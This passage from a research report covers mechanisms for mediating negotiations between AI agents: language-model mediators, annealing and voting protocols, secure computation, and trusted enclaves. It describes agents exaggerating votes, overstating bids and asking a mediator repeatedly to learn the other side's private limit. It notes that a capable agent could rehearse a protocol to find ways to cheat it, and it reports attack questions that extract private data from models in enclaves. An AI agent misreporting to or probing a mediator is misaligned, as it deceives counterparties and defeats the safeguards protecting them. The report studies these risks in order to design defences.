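How quickly agents can use a mechanism may therefore matter as much as whether it can enforce a deal. This is encouraging for mediators that agents can call with a single message. It is weaker evidence about complex negotiations, where agreeing on what the mediator should do could take as long as agreeing on a contract.

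### Checking messages between agents

Albayaydh and Zhao (August 2026) tested a more modest kind of third party, a program that sits between two agents and checks each message before passing it on. The program sends back any message that breaks the rules of the negotiation, such as an offer made after the deadline. If an offer is allowed but looks like a mistake, such as one worse for its sender than the sender's previous offer, the program passes it on with a note. The program can't detect a misleading argument inside a valid message.

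In the bargaining test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its favourite good was worth 400 in total, while splitting both goods equally was worth 300, or 75% of the maximum.

| Average share of the maximum, in trials that reached a deal | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
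|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

The checks made little difference to the average, but they made the results more consistent. The standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points for the smaller model, but only from 6.6 to 5.8 for the larger one. In a third test, three agents had to agree on how to divide five tasks. They reached a deal in only 1 of 24 trials, apparently because of problems with the set-up as well as the difficulty of the test.

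The test of honest bidding in an auction is the more important result for mediators that rely on private reports. The bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Llama 4 Scout always bid its exact value, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 3.3% of trials. When Llama 3.1 8B valued the item at 90, it bid between 75 and 100, which was always enough to win. But if a rival had valued the item at 80, a bid of 75 would have given the item to the wrong agent.

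A rule that rewards honesty therefore doesn't guarantee honest agents. The two models didn't differ in who won the auctions, so an operator who looked only at the winners could replace the model behind an agent without noticing a change in how honestly it reports. The choice of model also mattered in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), where language models bargained over supply deals with private information. The tier of model significantly affected how often they agreed, how long they took and how much of the possible gain they achieved.

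Albayaydh and Zhao used two small models from the same family, and stronger models may well follow such rules more accurately. A mediator could also allow for errors, as with strong and weak parties, by choosing a rule under which slightly wrong reports do little harm.

### When the mediator is a language model

Experiments with fixed-rule mediators don't test how well a language model decides what to say and when to say it. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, tested eight frontier models as mediators. They built 40 disputes from real conflicts in areas such as health care, business and international relations. Other language models played the disputants, each with private priorities and a fallback if the talks failed. The mediator saw the background and the conversation, but not the private information. Yun and colleagues kept only disputes that had ended without agreement in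 three trial runs with no mediator.

They scored each conversation from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), and measured how much of the remaining gap the mediator closed:

consensus gain = (score with mediator − score without) / (1 − score without).

For example, if the disputants reach 0.4 alone and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed 0.2 of the remaining 0.6 gap, or a third. The best model closed about a third of the gap on average. Results varied sharply with the disputants' emotions, culture and bargaining style, the number of parties, and the length of their history.

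*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test built from Harvard negotiation exercises, compared two mediator designs. When the parties were highly competitive, agreement rose during the talks by 10.65 percentage points with a mediator that looked for the social and emotional causes of a deadlock, and by 7.01 points with a generic mediator.

These results apply only loosely to agents that bargain for firms. The disputants were language models playing people, with tempers and loyalties that a purchasing agent might not have. More importantly, both studies measured agreement, not the parties' gains. In the $100 dispute between strong and weak parties, a mediator that persuaded a strong party to accept $50 would score well, even though that party could expect $52.50 from fighting. Any mediator would also score well if the language-model agents gave way too easily.

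Studies with people partly share this limitation. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a language model guided 154 groups of three people through several tasks, including a negotiation over real money in which some members had more bargaining power than others. The model used rules it had learned from earlier conversations. Compared with expert-written instructions for each task, these rules made people more comfortable speaking and reduced friction, with about a quarter fewer interventions. They didn't make the groups more productive, and the study had no groups without a facilitator for comparison. Reducing friction is valuable to people but may be of little use to AI agents.

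*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared what the parties gained with AI and human mediators in disputes between a buyer and a seller. The AI mediator's advantage in points for the seller grew with the scope for trade-offs between issues. The corresponding result for the two sides' combined points just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI also suggested trade-offs more often than the human mediators, which could explain the difference, though the study did not test this directly.

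In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model negotiators information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood it accurately and early, but they didn't reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring the agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient. A language-model mediator could have the same weakness, and then honest reports of both sides' preferences would not be enough for it to find a good deal.

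## Finding joint gains when there are many issues

A mediator that knows what both sides want still has to search for a contract that suits them, and the search gets harder with every term. A contract with 50 terms and two options for each has about 10¹⁵ possible versions. Checking all of them at a million per second would take about 36 years.

The terms of a contract are often linked, so the value of one can depend on the others. Ito, Hattori and Klein's *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* gives the example of engineers designing a car, who can't just add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine. If each term had a fixed value to each side, the number of possible contracts would matter less, because the agents could value the terms one by one and trade the ones they cared about less for the ones they cared about more.

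### A deal that no single change can reach

Suppose the clinic and the dealer have settled on $9,000 for the ultrasound scanner and are now discussing three optional terms. The dealer could service the scanner for three years, which is worth $600 to the clinic and costs the dealer $700. The clinic could let the dealer monitor the scanner remotely, which costs the clinic $100 in extra IT work but cuts the dealer's servicing cost from $700 to $100. The clinic could also agree to buy its supplies from the dealer, which costs the clinic $200 and earns the dealer $300.

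| Terms added | Clinic | Dealer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Service | 600 | −700 | −100 |
| Monitoring | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Supplies | −200 | 300 | 100 |
| Service and monitoring | 500 | −100 | 400 |
| Service and supplies | 400 | −400 | 0 |
| Monitoring and supplies | −300 | 300 | 0 |
| All three | 300 | 200 | 500 |

If the agents consider the terms one at a time and either can veto a change, they will add none, because each term on its own hurts one of them. Each pair of terms also hurts one of them, and only the full package leaves both better off.

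Adjusting the price to compensate the loser doesn't solve the problem. The agents would then accept any change that raised the total, so they would add the supplies and gain $100. They would stop there and miss the other $400, because adding either service or monitoring would bring the total back to zero.

*Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) measured this effect in simulations. A mediator that changed one term at a time, and kept only the changes both agents liked, reached 98% of the best possible total when the terms were independent, but 87% when the value of each term depended on the others. Ordinary haggling also did worse when terms were linked, according to *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), by the same researchers. Each agent started from its own favourite contract and conceded as little as possible at each step. They found the best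 deals for independent terms but averaged 94% of the optimum for linked ones.

### One draft that everyone votes on

Human mediators have a standard method for complicated negotiations, which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). The parties criticise a single draft that belongs to neither of them, instead of trading rival proposals. The mediator revises the draft in response and asks for more criticism, until the draft is good enough for both parties.

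Klein and colleagues turned this into a protocol for software:

1. The mediator produces a random draft.
2. Each agent votes to accept or reject it.
3. If both accept, the mediator changes one randomly chosen clause and asks them to vote on the new draft.
4. If either rejects, the mediator returns to the last draft that both accepted and tries a different change.
5. The process stops after a fixed number of proposals.

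Their test contract had 100 clauses, each either in or out, which makes about 10³⁰ possible contracts. To give the agents linked preferences, the researchers assigned each agent a table of random numbers between −1 and 1, with one number for every pair of clauses. A contract's value to an agent was the sum of the numbers for all the pairs it contained:

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ,

where Sᵢ is 1 if clause i is in the contract and 0 if it is not, and Hᵢⱼ is the agent's number for clauses i and j.

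They compared two ways of voting. A "hill-climber" accepts a draft only if it is better for that agent than the last one both accepted. An "annealer" sometimes accepts a worse draft. The name comes from simulated annealing, a search method that tolerates setbacks early on so as not to get stuck on the first small peak it finds. If a change would cost the agent an amount L, the annealer accepts it with probability

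e^(−L/T).

T is a "temperature" that starts high and falls during the negotiation. In the scanner example, an annealer at a temperature of 200 accepts a loss of $100 about 61% of the time and a loss of $700 about 3% of the time. At a temperature of 20, it accepts even the $100 loss less than 1% of the time, so it behaves almost like a hill-climber.

Two annealers could reach the full scanner package by adding monitoring, then service, then supplies. The first step costs the clinic $100, the second costs the dealer $100, and the third costs the clinic $200. Both still gain overall.

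### Why stubborn voters win

In the 100-clause simulations, the pair did much better when both agents voted flexibly than when both voted stubbornly, but an agent did much worse if it was the only one voting flexibly. The table shows each agent's result as a share of the best it could have had, and the total as a share of the best possible total.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
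| Two hill-climbers | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Hill-climber and annealer | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Two annealers | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

An agent gets more by hill-climbing than by annealing, whichever method the other agent uses. Against a hill-climber it gets about 0.73 instead of 0.51, and against an annealer it gets 0.99 instead of 0.84. This makes the choice of method a Prisoner's Dilemma, since two hill-climbers each get less than two annealers would.

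The annealer does badly because it accepts losses to reach later gains, while the hill-climber blocks any change that would make up for those losses. For example, if the clinic's agent is an annealer and accepts the supplies term, the dealer's hill-climbing agent gains $300 and will reject service and monitoring. This leaves the clinic $200 worse off, and the dealer's agent will also veto removing the supplies term.

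An annealer could watch how often its opponent accepts drafts and become stubborn in response. But Klein and colleagues found that it took several hundred proposals to tell an annealer from a hill-climber, and that 40–60% of the final total was already settled after the first 100. In one set of runs, an agent that started flexible and then switched scored 340 against a hill-climber's 500. It would have scored 180 by staying flexible and 400 by being stubborn throughout. Starting at a lower temperature protected the annealer, but then the pair did hardly better than two hill-climbers.

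AI agents are likely to face this dilemma too. An agent instructed to get the best terms for its principal is close to a hill-climber, and it can claim to be flexible without giving anything up.

### Letting the mediator take the risk

Klein and colleagues solved this by letting the agents be stubborn and making the mediator the annealer. Early in the negotiation, the mediator sometimes continues from a draft that one or both agents have rejected, but it does so less often as time passes. Because the mediator accepts losses on both sides, neither agent has to offer to take one.

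Simple accept and reject votes didn't give the mediator enough information, and the results were well below those of two annealers. Each agent therefore also marked its vote as strong or weak. A strong accept counted as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2. The mediator kept any change whose votes added up to zero or more, and occasionally one with a negative score. The results then averaged about 99% of the optimum.

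In the scanner example, suppose an agent's vote is strong if the change would gain or lose it more than $250. The mediator first proposes the supplies term. The dealer's agent strongly accepts it and the clinic's agent weakly rejects it, so the score is 0 and the mediator keeps the term. It then proposes monitoring, which costs the clinic $100 and does nothing for the dealer yet. Both agents weakly reject it, so the score is −2. The mediator may keep monitoring anyway, and does so 37% of the time if it uses the annealing formula with a temperature of 2. If it keeps monitoring and then proposes service, the clinic's strong accept cancels the dealer's weak reject, and the draft has all three terms. Removing any one of them would score −2, so the mediator will settle on this package once its temperature has fallen.

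### Votes that exaggerate

An agent can abuse this system by calling all its votes strong. The mediator will then accept every change that the agent likes and the other agent only weakly opposes, while an honest agent can't overrule the exaggerator. Klein and colleagues found that exaggeration recreated the dilemma, since an exaggerator got 0.93 and its honest opponent 0.66.

Rationing strong votes didn't work. A low limit deprived the mediator of useful information, while a high one allowed an exaggerator to save its strong votes for the end and shift the contract in its favor when the other agent had none left.

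Limiting how often the mediator overruled each agent did work. The mediator overrules an agent when it accepts a change that the agent opposes and the other agent supports. Under the new rule, the number of times one agent had been overruled could never exceed the other's by more than three.

| Share of its own best result | Both honest | One exaggerates | Both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on overrides | 0.84 each | exaggerator 0.93, honest agent 0.66 | 0.81 each |
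| Lead of at most three | 0.84 each | exaggerator 0.78, honest agent 0.81 | 0.79 each |

With the limit, an agent does better by being honest whatever the other does, and two honest agents still reach 98% of the best total. Both agents must now use overrides at about the same rate. An honest agent uses nearly all of its overrides on changes that matter to it, while an exaggerator wastes some on small gains.

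This is evidence from simulations, not a proof. The limit held up against agents that exaggerated all the time, at random or only near the end, but a capable AI agent could run the published protocol against itself thousands of times to find a better way to cheat. Some loss would be unsurprising anyway, because no voluntary rule can secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, even when price is the only issue.

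### Doing without the mediator

A mediator that may ignore votes could do so selectively to favour one side, so Klein and colleagues designed a version that the agents run themselves. Each agent starts with two tokens. They agree on a starting temperature and how fast it will fall, then take turns proposing a change to one clause. The other agent votes, and if the combined score is negative, a roll of dice that both can see decides whether the change goes through. An agent that gets its way despite the other's objection gives the other a token, and an agent with no tokens can't overrule the other.

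This version also averaged 99% of the optimum, and it needed about 200 exchanges, while each run with the mediator took 2,500 proposals. The mediator had changed clauses at random, with no information about which drafts were sensible, whereas the agents could propose the changes that helped them most.

Two AI agents that can agree on a protocol and a fair source of random numbers may not need a mediator for this kind of search. They would still have to agree on the starting draft and the temperature, which a mediator could simply set. Software can vote on 2,500 versions of a contract, which a person could hardly do. However, every vote reveals a little about what the agent's principal wants.

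The simulated contracts were also fairly easy to optimise. Clauses interacted only in pairs, and a simple search for one agent's favourite contract usually got within about 3% of the best a more powerful method found. The full scanner package also has a pairwise link, between service and monitoring. Real contracts can have clauses that matter only when several others are present, and Klein and colleagues expected these to need stronger search methods.

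### Bidding on regions of the contract space

A search that uses a single draft covers one contract at a time. In 2007, Ito and colleagues instead had the agents do most of the searching privately and then tell the mediator which groups of contracts they like.

In this model, an agent's preferences consist of constraints, each with a value. A clinic might assign 40 points to delivery in weeks 1–4 with 2–5 years of service, and 30 points to delivery in weeks 3–6 with 1–3 years of service. Contracts that meet both constraints are worth 70 points. When many constraints overlap, the agent's value for the possible contracts has many separate peaks.

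The protocol has four steps. First, each agent samples contracts at random from the whole space. Second, it adjusts each one, using simulated annealing to find a better contract nearby. Third, for each good contract it finds, the agent works out the whole surrounding region that satisfies the same constraints, and submits that region and its value as a bid. The clinic's agent would bid 70 for delivery in weeks 3–4 with 2–3 years of service. Fourth, the mediator looks for combinations of bids, one from each agent, whose regions overlap, and picks the combination with the highest total value. If the dealer's agent bids 50 for weeks 4–8 with 1–2 years of service, the two bids overlap at delivery in week 4 with two years of service, for a total of 120.

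Bidding on regions makes an overlap much more likely than bidding on single contracts, because two agents searching separately are unlikely to pick exactly the same contract. It also lets a few bids cover many contracts. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each submits 100 bids, there are 10,000 combinations for two agents and 10 billion for five. The mediator can drop some combinations early, since two bids that don't overlap can't be part of the same deal, but it may still have to limit how many bids each agent submits. A mediator that could check ten million combinations could accept about 3,160 bids from each of two agents, but only 25 from each of five and five from each of ten.

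Adding issues also makes deals harder to find, because the space of possible deals grows while the number of bids doesn't. The bids then cover a smaller share of that space and may not overlap, in which case the mediator finds no deal even if a good one exists.

Fujita, Ito and Klein (2008), in *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations*, proposed a protocol that limits how much of its preferences each agent has to reveal. A few representatives look for a deal among themselves and then propose it to the other agents, so the mediator has fewer bids to combine. Agents that have revealed more are more likely to become representatives, which gives agents a reason to reveal some of their preferences. Hattori, Klein and Ito (2007) had the agents and the mediator narrow the space of possible agreements in several phases, so that no agent had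 to describe its preferences over the whole space. This method remained practical with up to ten agents.

Another way to shorten the search is to find out which issues are linked. *Scalable Negotiation Protocol based on Issue-Grouping for Highly Nonlinear Situation* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2010) describes a method that divides the issues into groups that mostly don't affect each other, searches each group separately and combines the results. Thirty yes-or-no issues make more than a billion possible contracts, but three independent groups of ten have only 1,024 combinations each, or 3,072 to check in all. However, the grouping can miss a link. If the scanner's service contract and remote monitoring ended up in different groups, the mediator would miss most of the gain.

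AI agents could use any of these protocols if they can value contracts consistently, which is easier with a spreadsheet of costs than with a paragraph of instructions. Single-text voting is less demanding, because an agent only has to compare two drafts. Agents also have to be honest, and an obvious way for them to cheat is to overstate the value of a favourite region in their bids.

### Mediators that can write new terms

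All of these protocols search only the issues that somebody has already listed. If nobody had thought of remote monitoring, no contract they could find would have made both the clinic and the dealer better off than the plain sale. A language-model mediator could suggest the missing term. It could also propose several changes at once, which would avoid the bad intermediate drafts that make annealing necessary.

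Experiments so far mostly test whether such mediators help people, or models playing people, agree. In *ProMediate*, Liu and colleagues used six cases with several parties and topics. In one, a drug company and a health insurer negotiate over the price of a new drug and its place on the insurer's list of covered drugs. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played the human parties, each with a ranking of the options for every topic. The mediator was another language model, which read the conversation and decided after each message whether to speak.

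GPT-4.1 inferred each party's position from its messages and scored how closely each pair of parties agreed. It was also the mediator in the results below. The table shows how much the average score rose between the first ten turns and the last ten. The "social" mediator looked for the causes of a deadlock before choosing a strategy.

| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
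|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No particular style | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competitive | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The social mediator helped competitive parties, but the generic one made almost no difference to them. Parties that preferred to settle the easy topics first did better without any mediator, perhaps because mediation interrupted progress they were already making. A mediator that can stay silent must therefore also choose the right moments to do so. Evaluators need to check a mediator's results even when its remarks seem good, because Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how intelligent an intervention looked and how much agreement improved after it. They suggest that some parties rejected good advice, and that a good mediator may need to bring a hidden disagreement into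 the open before resolving it.

The agreement score depends on shared goals and a cooperative tone as well as acceptance of terms, so a high score doesn't mean the parties found the best package.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, from 2026, came closer to measuring joint gains. Its 164 sellers were people recruited online, but the buyer was always a language model, GPT-4o. The buyer complained of receiving the wrong basketball jersey, and the dispute covered four issues: a refund, the buyer's bad review of the seller, the seller's bad review of the buyer, and apologies. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues by importance and could earn a bonus for getting the important ones. Sellers had no mediator, a human mediator or an AI mediator. The human mediators were also recruited online and had no professional training. For the AI mediator, a small version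 of GPT-5 decided when to intervene and the full version wrote the message.

The disputes had room for trade-offs because the two sides cared about different things. The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its review up. The average seller put 38.9 points on refusing the refund and 30.3 on having that review removed. If the buyer gets a full refund and removes the review, these two issues yield 57 points for the buyer and 30.3 for the seller, a total of 87.3. With no refund and the review left up, the total is only 52.9. (The average seller would still prefer the second outcome on these issues alone, so the buyer might have to concede something else, such as an apology.)

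The AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to intervene, compared with 7% for the human mediators. They also intervened more often, 7.1 times per dispute compared with 6.2, but that difference is too small to explain the whole gap. Their messages did more things at once and were more specific. One proposed a brief apology from the buyer in exchange for an updated review and a 20% store credit. A typical human suggestion was that both sides would have to make some compromises.

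It is less clear how much the suggestions helped. The seller or buyer walked away from 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% with none and 58.0% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The analysis of points compared AI mediators only with human ones, so it doesn't show that an AI mediator was better than none. Better-trained human mediators might also have suggested more trade-offs.

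Both kinds of mediator could see the two sides' points, which removed much of the difficulty. A mediator usually has to find out what each side cares about. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested this with 38 students preparing for an imaginary dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked for 8–10 minutes to either a professional mediator or a system built on GPT-4o. The system estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

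It was also too agreeable. About 37% of its messages affirmed the student's views in some way, nearly twice the professionals' rate. After the conversation, students rated the issues as slightly more important if they had talked to the AI (up 0.20 on a five-point scale) and less important if they had talked to a professional (down 0.36). This matters because a party that thinks every issue is vital has little to trade. In a second study, Bergen and Kraus told the system to challenge vague answers and be less validating, which cut the share of affirming messages to 16.8%.

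An AI agent could send the mediator its priorities directly, so the mediator's skill at drawing them out would matter less than it does with people, and the agent's incentives to misstate them would matter more. None of these three studies tested the mediator with agents that were trying to manipulate it.

A language model could also write the drafts for a voting protocol. The agents would vote on each draft, with a limit on how many more overrides one agent could have than the other. This might take far fewer proposals than making random changes, and the mediator wouldn't need either agent's full preferences. Voting would also check the model's judgement. This would be useful because language-model negotiators that understand the other side's preferences don't reliably turn that knowledge into better deals. However, each agent would have to judge which of two long drafts was better for its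 principal, even when the mediator had just invented a clause that the agent's instructions didn't mention.

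## Making the mediator itself trustworthy: secrecy and proof of what it runs

An agent that tells a mediator its price limit has to trust the mediator to keep the limit secret, follow the rule it announced, and have a rule that gives good answers. Cryptography and special hardware can help keep the limit secret and prove which rule is running. They can't improve the rule itself, so a mediator can prove which model it runs and still give biased answers.

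Whether parties report honestly can depend on the mediator keeping reports secret and proving what it runs. In the $100 dispute between strong and weak parties, for instance, weak parties would lose their reason to be honest if the operator leaked reports or overrode the rule to rescue a deal.

### Doing without a mediator

Agents can sometimes avoid the problem by computing the mediator's answer themselves. In Andrew Yao's 1982 millionaires' problem, two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much either has. The scanner sale has the same form, because the agents want to know only whether the clinic's limit is at least as high as the dealer's floor.

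Secure multi-party computation solves such problems by having the parties exchange messages. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) gives the standard definition, in which honest parties get the correct result and dishonest parties learn nothing about the others' inputs beyond what the result reveals.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for two parties, called a garbled circuit. In the scanner sale, the clinic's agent would write the comparison as a network of simple logic gates and encrypt each gate's table of results. The dealer's agent would then collect the keys that match its floor, through a procedure that hides from the clinic's agent which keys it took. It would use those keys to work through the gates to an encrypted answer, then decode that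 answer with a final key from the clinic's agent. Neither agent sees the other's figure.

A larger group of agents can replace a mediator by exchanging messages, even if some of them cheat. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) considers groups in which up to k agents may collude to raise their own payoffs and up to t others may do anything. The number of agents required, n, depends on how messages travel and whether the group can punish cheats.

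| Conditions | Agents required | If k = 1 and t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive in fixed rounds | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Fixed rounds, known payoffs and a way to punish cheats | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| Messages can be delayed without limit | n > 4k + 4t | 9 |
| Unlimited delays, with a small chance of error | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |

In fixed rounds, a group needs more than three agents for each one that might cheat, partly because a liar can tell different agents different things. If A gives C one figure, and B tells C that A gave it a different one, C can't tell whether A or B is lying, but a fourth agent can break the tie.

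Delays make cheating harder to detect, because an agent that refuses to send a message looks the same as one whose message is late. The other agents have to be able to finish without that message, so they may leave out an honest agent's report. Geffner and Halpern proved that the requirement of more than 4(k + t) agents can't be lowered in general. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that, with no malicious agents, more than 3k agents (or more than 4k with delays) are enough even if the agents don't believe threats that would be irrational to carry out.

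The difficulty with AI agents is knowing how many of them one party controls. Thirty agents can tolerate a coalition of nine in fixed rounds, but not if one firm secretly runs ten of them.

### Why two parties are the hard case

Most disputes in this report have two sides, which is too few to meet any of these thresholds. Two parties can still use encryption to keep their inputs secret from each other, but one usually learns the result first and can then stop before the other learns it.

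Suppose two firms toss a coin to choose a message format. Each sends the other a sealed random bit, and they then open the seals and add the bits. The firm that sees both bits first can claim a technical fault if it dislikes the result. Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can fully prevent this.

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proposed in 2000 that two players replace a mediator with a cryptographic protocol, and that each deter the other from quitting by threatening to play whatever would hurt the quitter most. Carrying out the threat may also hurt the punisher, so the threat may not be credible. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, proved that credible threats are enough to deter quitting only if every recommendation leaves a player expecting at least as much as it would get in its worst Nash equilibrium.

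The game of Chicken over computing time passes this test. Under the plan that gives each agent 5 on average, an agent told to yield expects 4. If it quits the protocol, the other agent can hold firm, and the quitter gets at most 2. The threat is credible because holding firm is the best reply to an agent that yields. But Hubáček and colleagues constructed games with four or more actions per player in which both players would like a mediator's plan, but no credible threat can hold them to the protocol.

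The millionaires' problem is easier to solve fairly than a coin toss. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) describes a protocol in which neither party gains by quitting early. Applied to the scanner sale, it would run through the possible prices from $8,000 upwards, one per round. The clinic's agent would learn the answer in the round for its own limit, and the dealer's agent in the round for its own floor. If one agent quits, the other assumes that the quitter's figure was that round's price.

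Suppose the clinic's limit is $8,500 and the dealer's floor is $9,500. The clinic's agent learns at $8,500 that there is no deal, and quits. The dealer's agent then assumes the clinic's limit is $8,500, which is below the dealer's floor, so it also concludes that there is no deal. The disadvantage is the number of rounds, which is 21 if prices go up in steps of $100 and 2,001 in steps of $1. Software can manage that for a single price, but the method becomes impractical for a contract with many terms. Asharov, Beimel and colleagues (2014), in *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, later worked out which yes-or-no questions two parties can settle fairly.

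### Hardware that proves what it runs

A neutral machine that sends both answers at once makes quitting pointless. But the agents need some assurance about what it does with their reports.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is hardware that runs code in isolation, even from the machine's owner. It encrypts its memory, and it can produce an attestation, which is signed evidence of which code it is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as

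σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).

The hash is a short fingerprint of the code, and the nonce is a fresh random number. An agent would use them as follows:

1. The agent sends the enclave a nonce.
2. The enclave computes the fingerprint of its code and signs it together with the nonce, using a secret key that the hardware protects.
3. The agent checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has reviewed. The nonce shows that the attestation isn't an old one.
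4. The agent sends its report in encrypted form, so that only the enclave can read it.

Attestation would let agents check that a mediator follows its announced rule even when breaking the rule looks tempting, as it did to the human mediators in the Columbia experiment. An attested program would quit the talks as often as the rule required, if it also drew its random numbers inside the enclave.

Enclaves now work with the graphics chips that run language models. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a private chat system that follows much the same steps with an Nvidia H100 chip. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* reports that standard software took 1.87 times as long in such an enclave, because of the encryption between processors. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which the slowdown was below 7%.

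### A language model as the trusted third party

Cryptography and a simple program in an enclave both need an exact statement of what to compute. This works for comparing two price limits, but not for two pages of conditions in ordinary language. Shumailov and colleagues therefore proposed using a capable model as the third party, provided that it keeps no memory of what it has read, that information can enter and leave only by fixed routes everyone can verify, and that the model is good enough at the task for the parties to rely on it.

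The parties agree beforehand on the model, its instructions, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. For the millionaires' problem, the inputs would be two whole numbers, and the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second". In a more realistic example, research groups submit descriptions of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing.

| | Secure multi-party computation | Model in an enclave |
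|---|---|---|
| Suitable task | an exactly defined calculation | judging reports in ordinary language |
| What the parties must trust | mathematical assumptions, or that not too many parties collude | the hardware, its maker and the model |
| Basis for the guarantee | proof | testing |
| Main cost | grows with the size of the calculation | about one run of the model |

In principle, parties could run a language model under encryption, combining the model's abilities with the secrecy encryption provides. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with a small model of 7 billion parameters. Parties might accept that wait for a one-word verdict, but a model that first reasoned for 1,000 tokens would take about three and a half days.

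Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace a simple calculation. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of 1,000 random graphs were valid, meaning that no two connected points had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time. It was correct in 83% of the cases it called valid, but it identified only 14% of the valid colourings. A mediator with the same pattern of errors would seldom report a deal that didn't exist, but it would miss most of the real ones.

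That model is from 2024, so its performance is weak evidence of what current models can do. The remedy Shumailov and colleagues suggest is still sensible, because even the old model was better at writing code to check a colouring than at checking one itself. A mediator could use a language model to turn two written reports into comparable terms, then leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program.

### What "deal possible" gives away

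Suppose the clinic and the dealer use a mediator of this kind. Their agents check the attestation, then send their reports. The clinic reports that it will pay up to $10,000, plus $600 for three years of service, and will accept remote monitoring for $100 off. The dealer reports a minimum price of $8,000 and its costs for service with and without remote access. The model identifies "monitoring" and "remote access" as the same thing and looks for terms that suit both sides. A separate program releases only "deal possible" or "no deal", and the enclave then erases everything.

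Even one such answer reveals something. If a clinic with a limit of $10,000 hears "no deal", it learns that the dealer wants more than $10,000. No technology can prevent this, because secure computation hides only what the answer doesn't imply.

The leak is much worse if an agent can ask again with a different limit. On price alone, for example, the clinic's agent might know that the dealer's floor is between $8,000 and $10,000. It reports a limit of $9,000 and is told "deal possible", so the floor is at most $9,000. It then gets the same answer for $8,500, $8,250 and $8,125, so after four questions it knows the floor to within $125. Eleven questions are enough to find it to the dollar. If the floor is $8,000, the agent can then offer exactly that and keep the whole $2,000 gain for the clinic.

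Having no memory protects each report, but it also prevents the mediator from recognising an agent that has already asked ten times. Something outside the model has to keep count, such as a simple program that records who has submitted a report but not its contents. The clinic could still send a second agent under another name, so the mediator would also need to check identities or charge a fee.

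Making the answer binding doesn't solve the problem, because the clinic's agent could start at $8,000, raise its limit by $100 after each "no deal", and buy at the first price that works. This takes up to 21 questions instead of a handful, but the clinic gets almost the same bargain.

A better defence is to choose a rule that reveals less. If the mediator proposes a fixed price of $9,000 and asks only whether both sides accept, the clinic can learn only whether the floor is above or below $9,000, however many times it asks. But this rule misses some worthwhile sales.

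### Leaks in longer answers

A mediator that proposes terms or explains itself can reveal far more than one that only gives a verdict. Duddu and He built and measured what they describe as the first complete system for private computation with a language model in an enclave. They ran models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an H100 for three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding what several private collections have in common, and searching a private database.

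The enclave alone protected the data from the machine's owner but not from the other parties' questions. When attackers wrote questions designed to extract names, places and other details, the unprotected models repeated some of those details word for word in 49–100% of answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checked each answer and had it rewritten if it revealed too much. After that, at most about 5% of answers on any test leaked anything, counting paraphrases.

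Five per cent is low for a single question, but a questioner can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time.

The test also leaves out price limits, the secret that matters most in bargaining, because the software that chose what the models had to protect looked only for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. The same model checked the answers for leaks and then judged whether they leaked, so it may have missed the same things both times.

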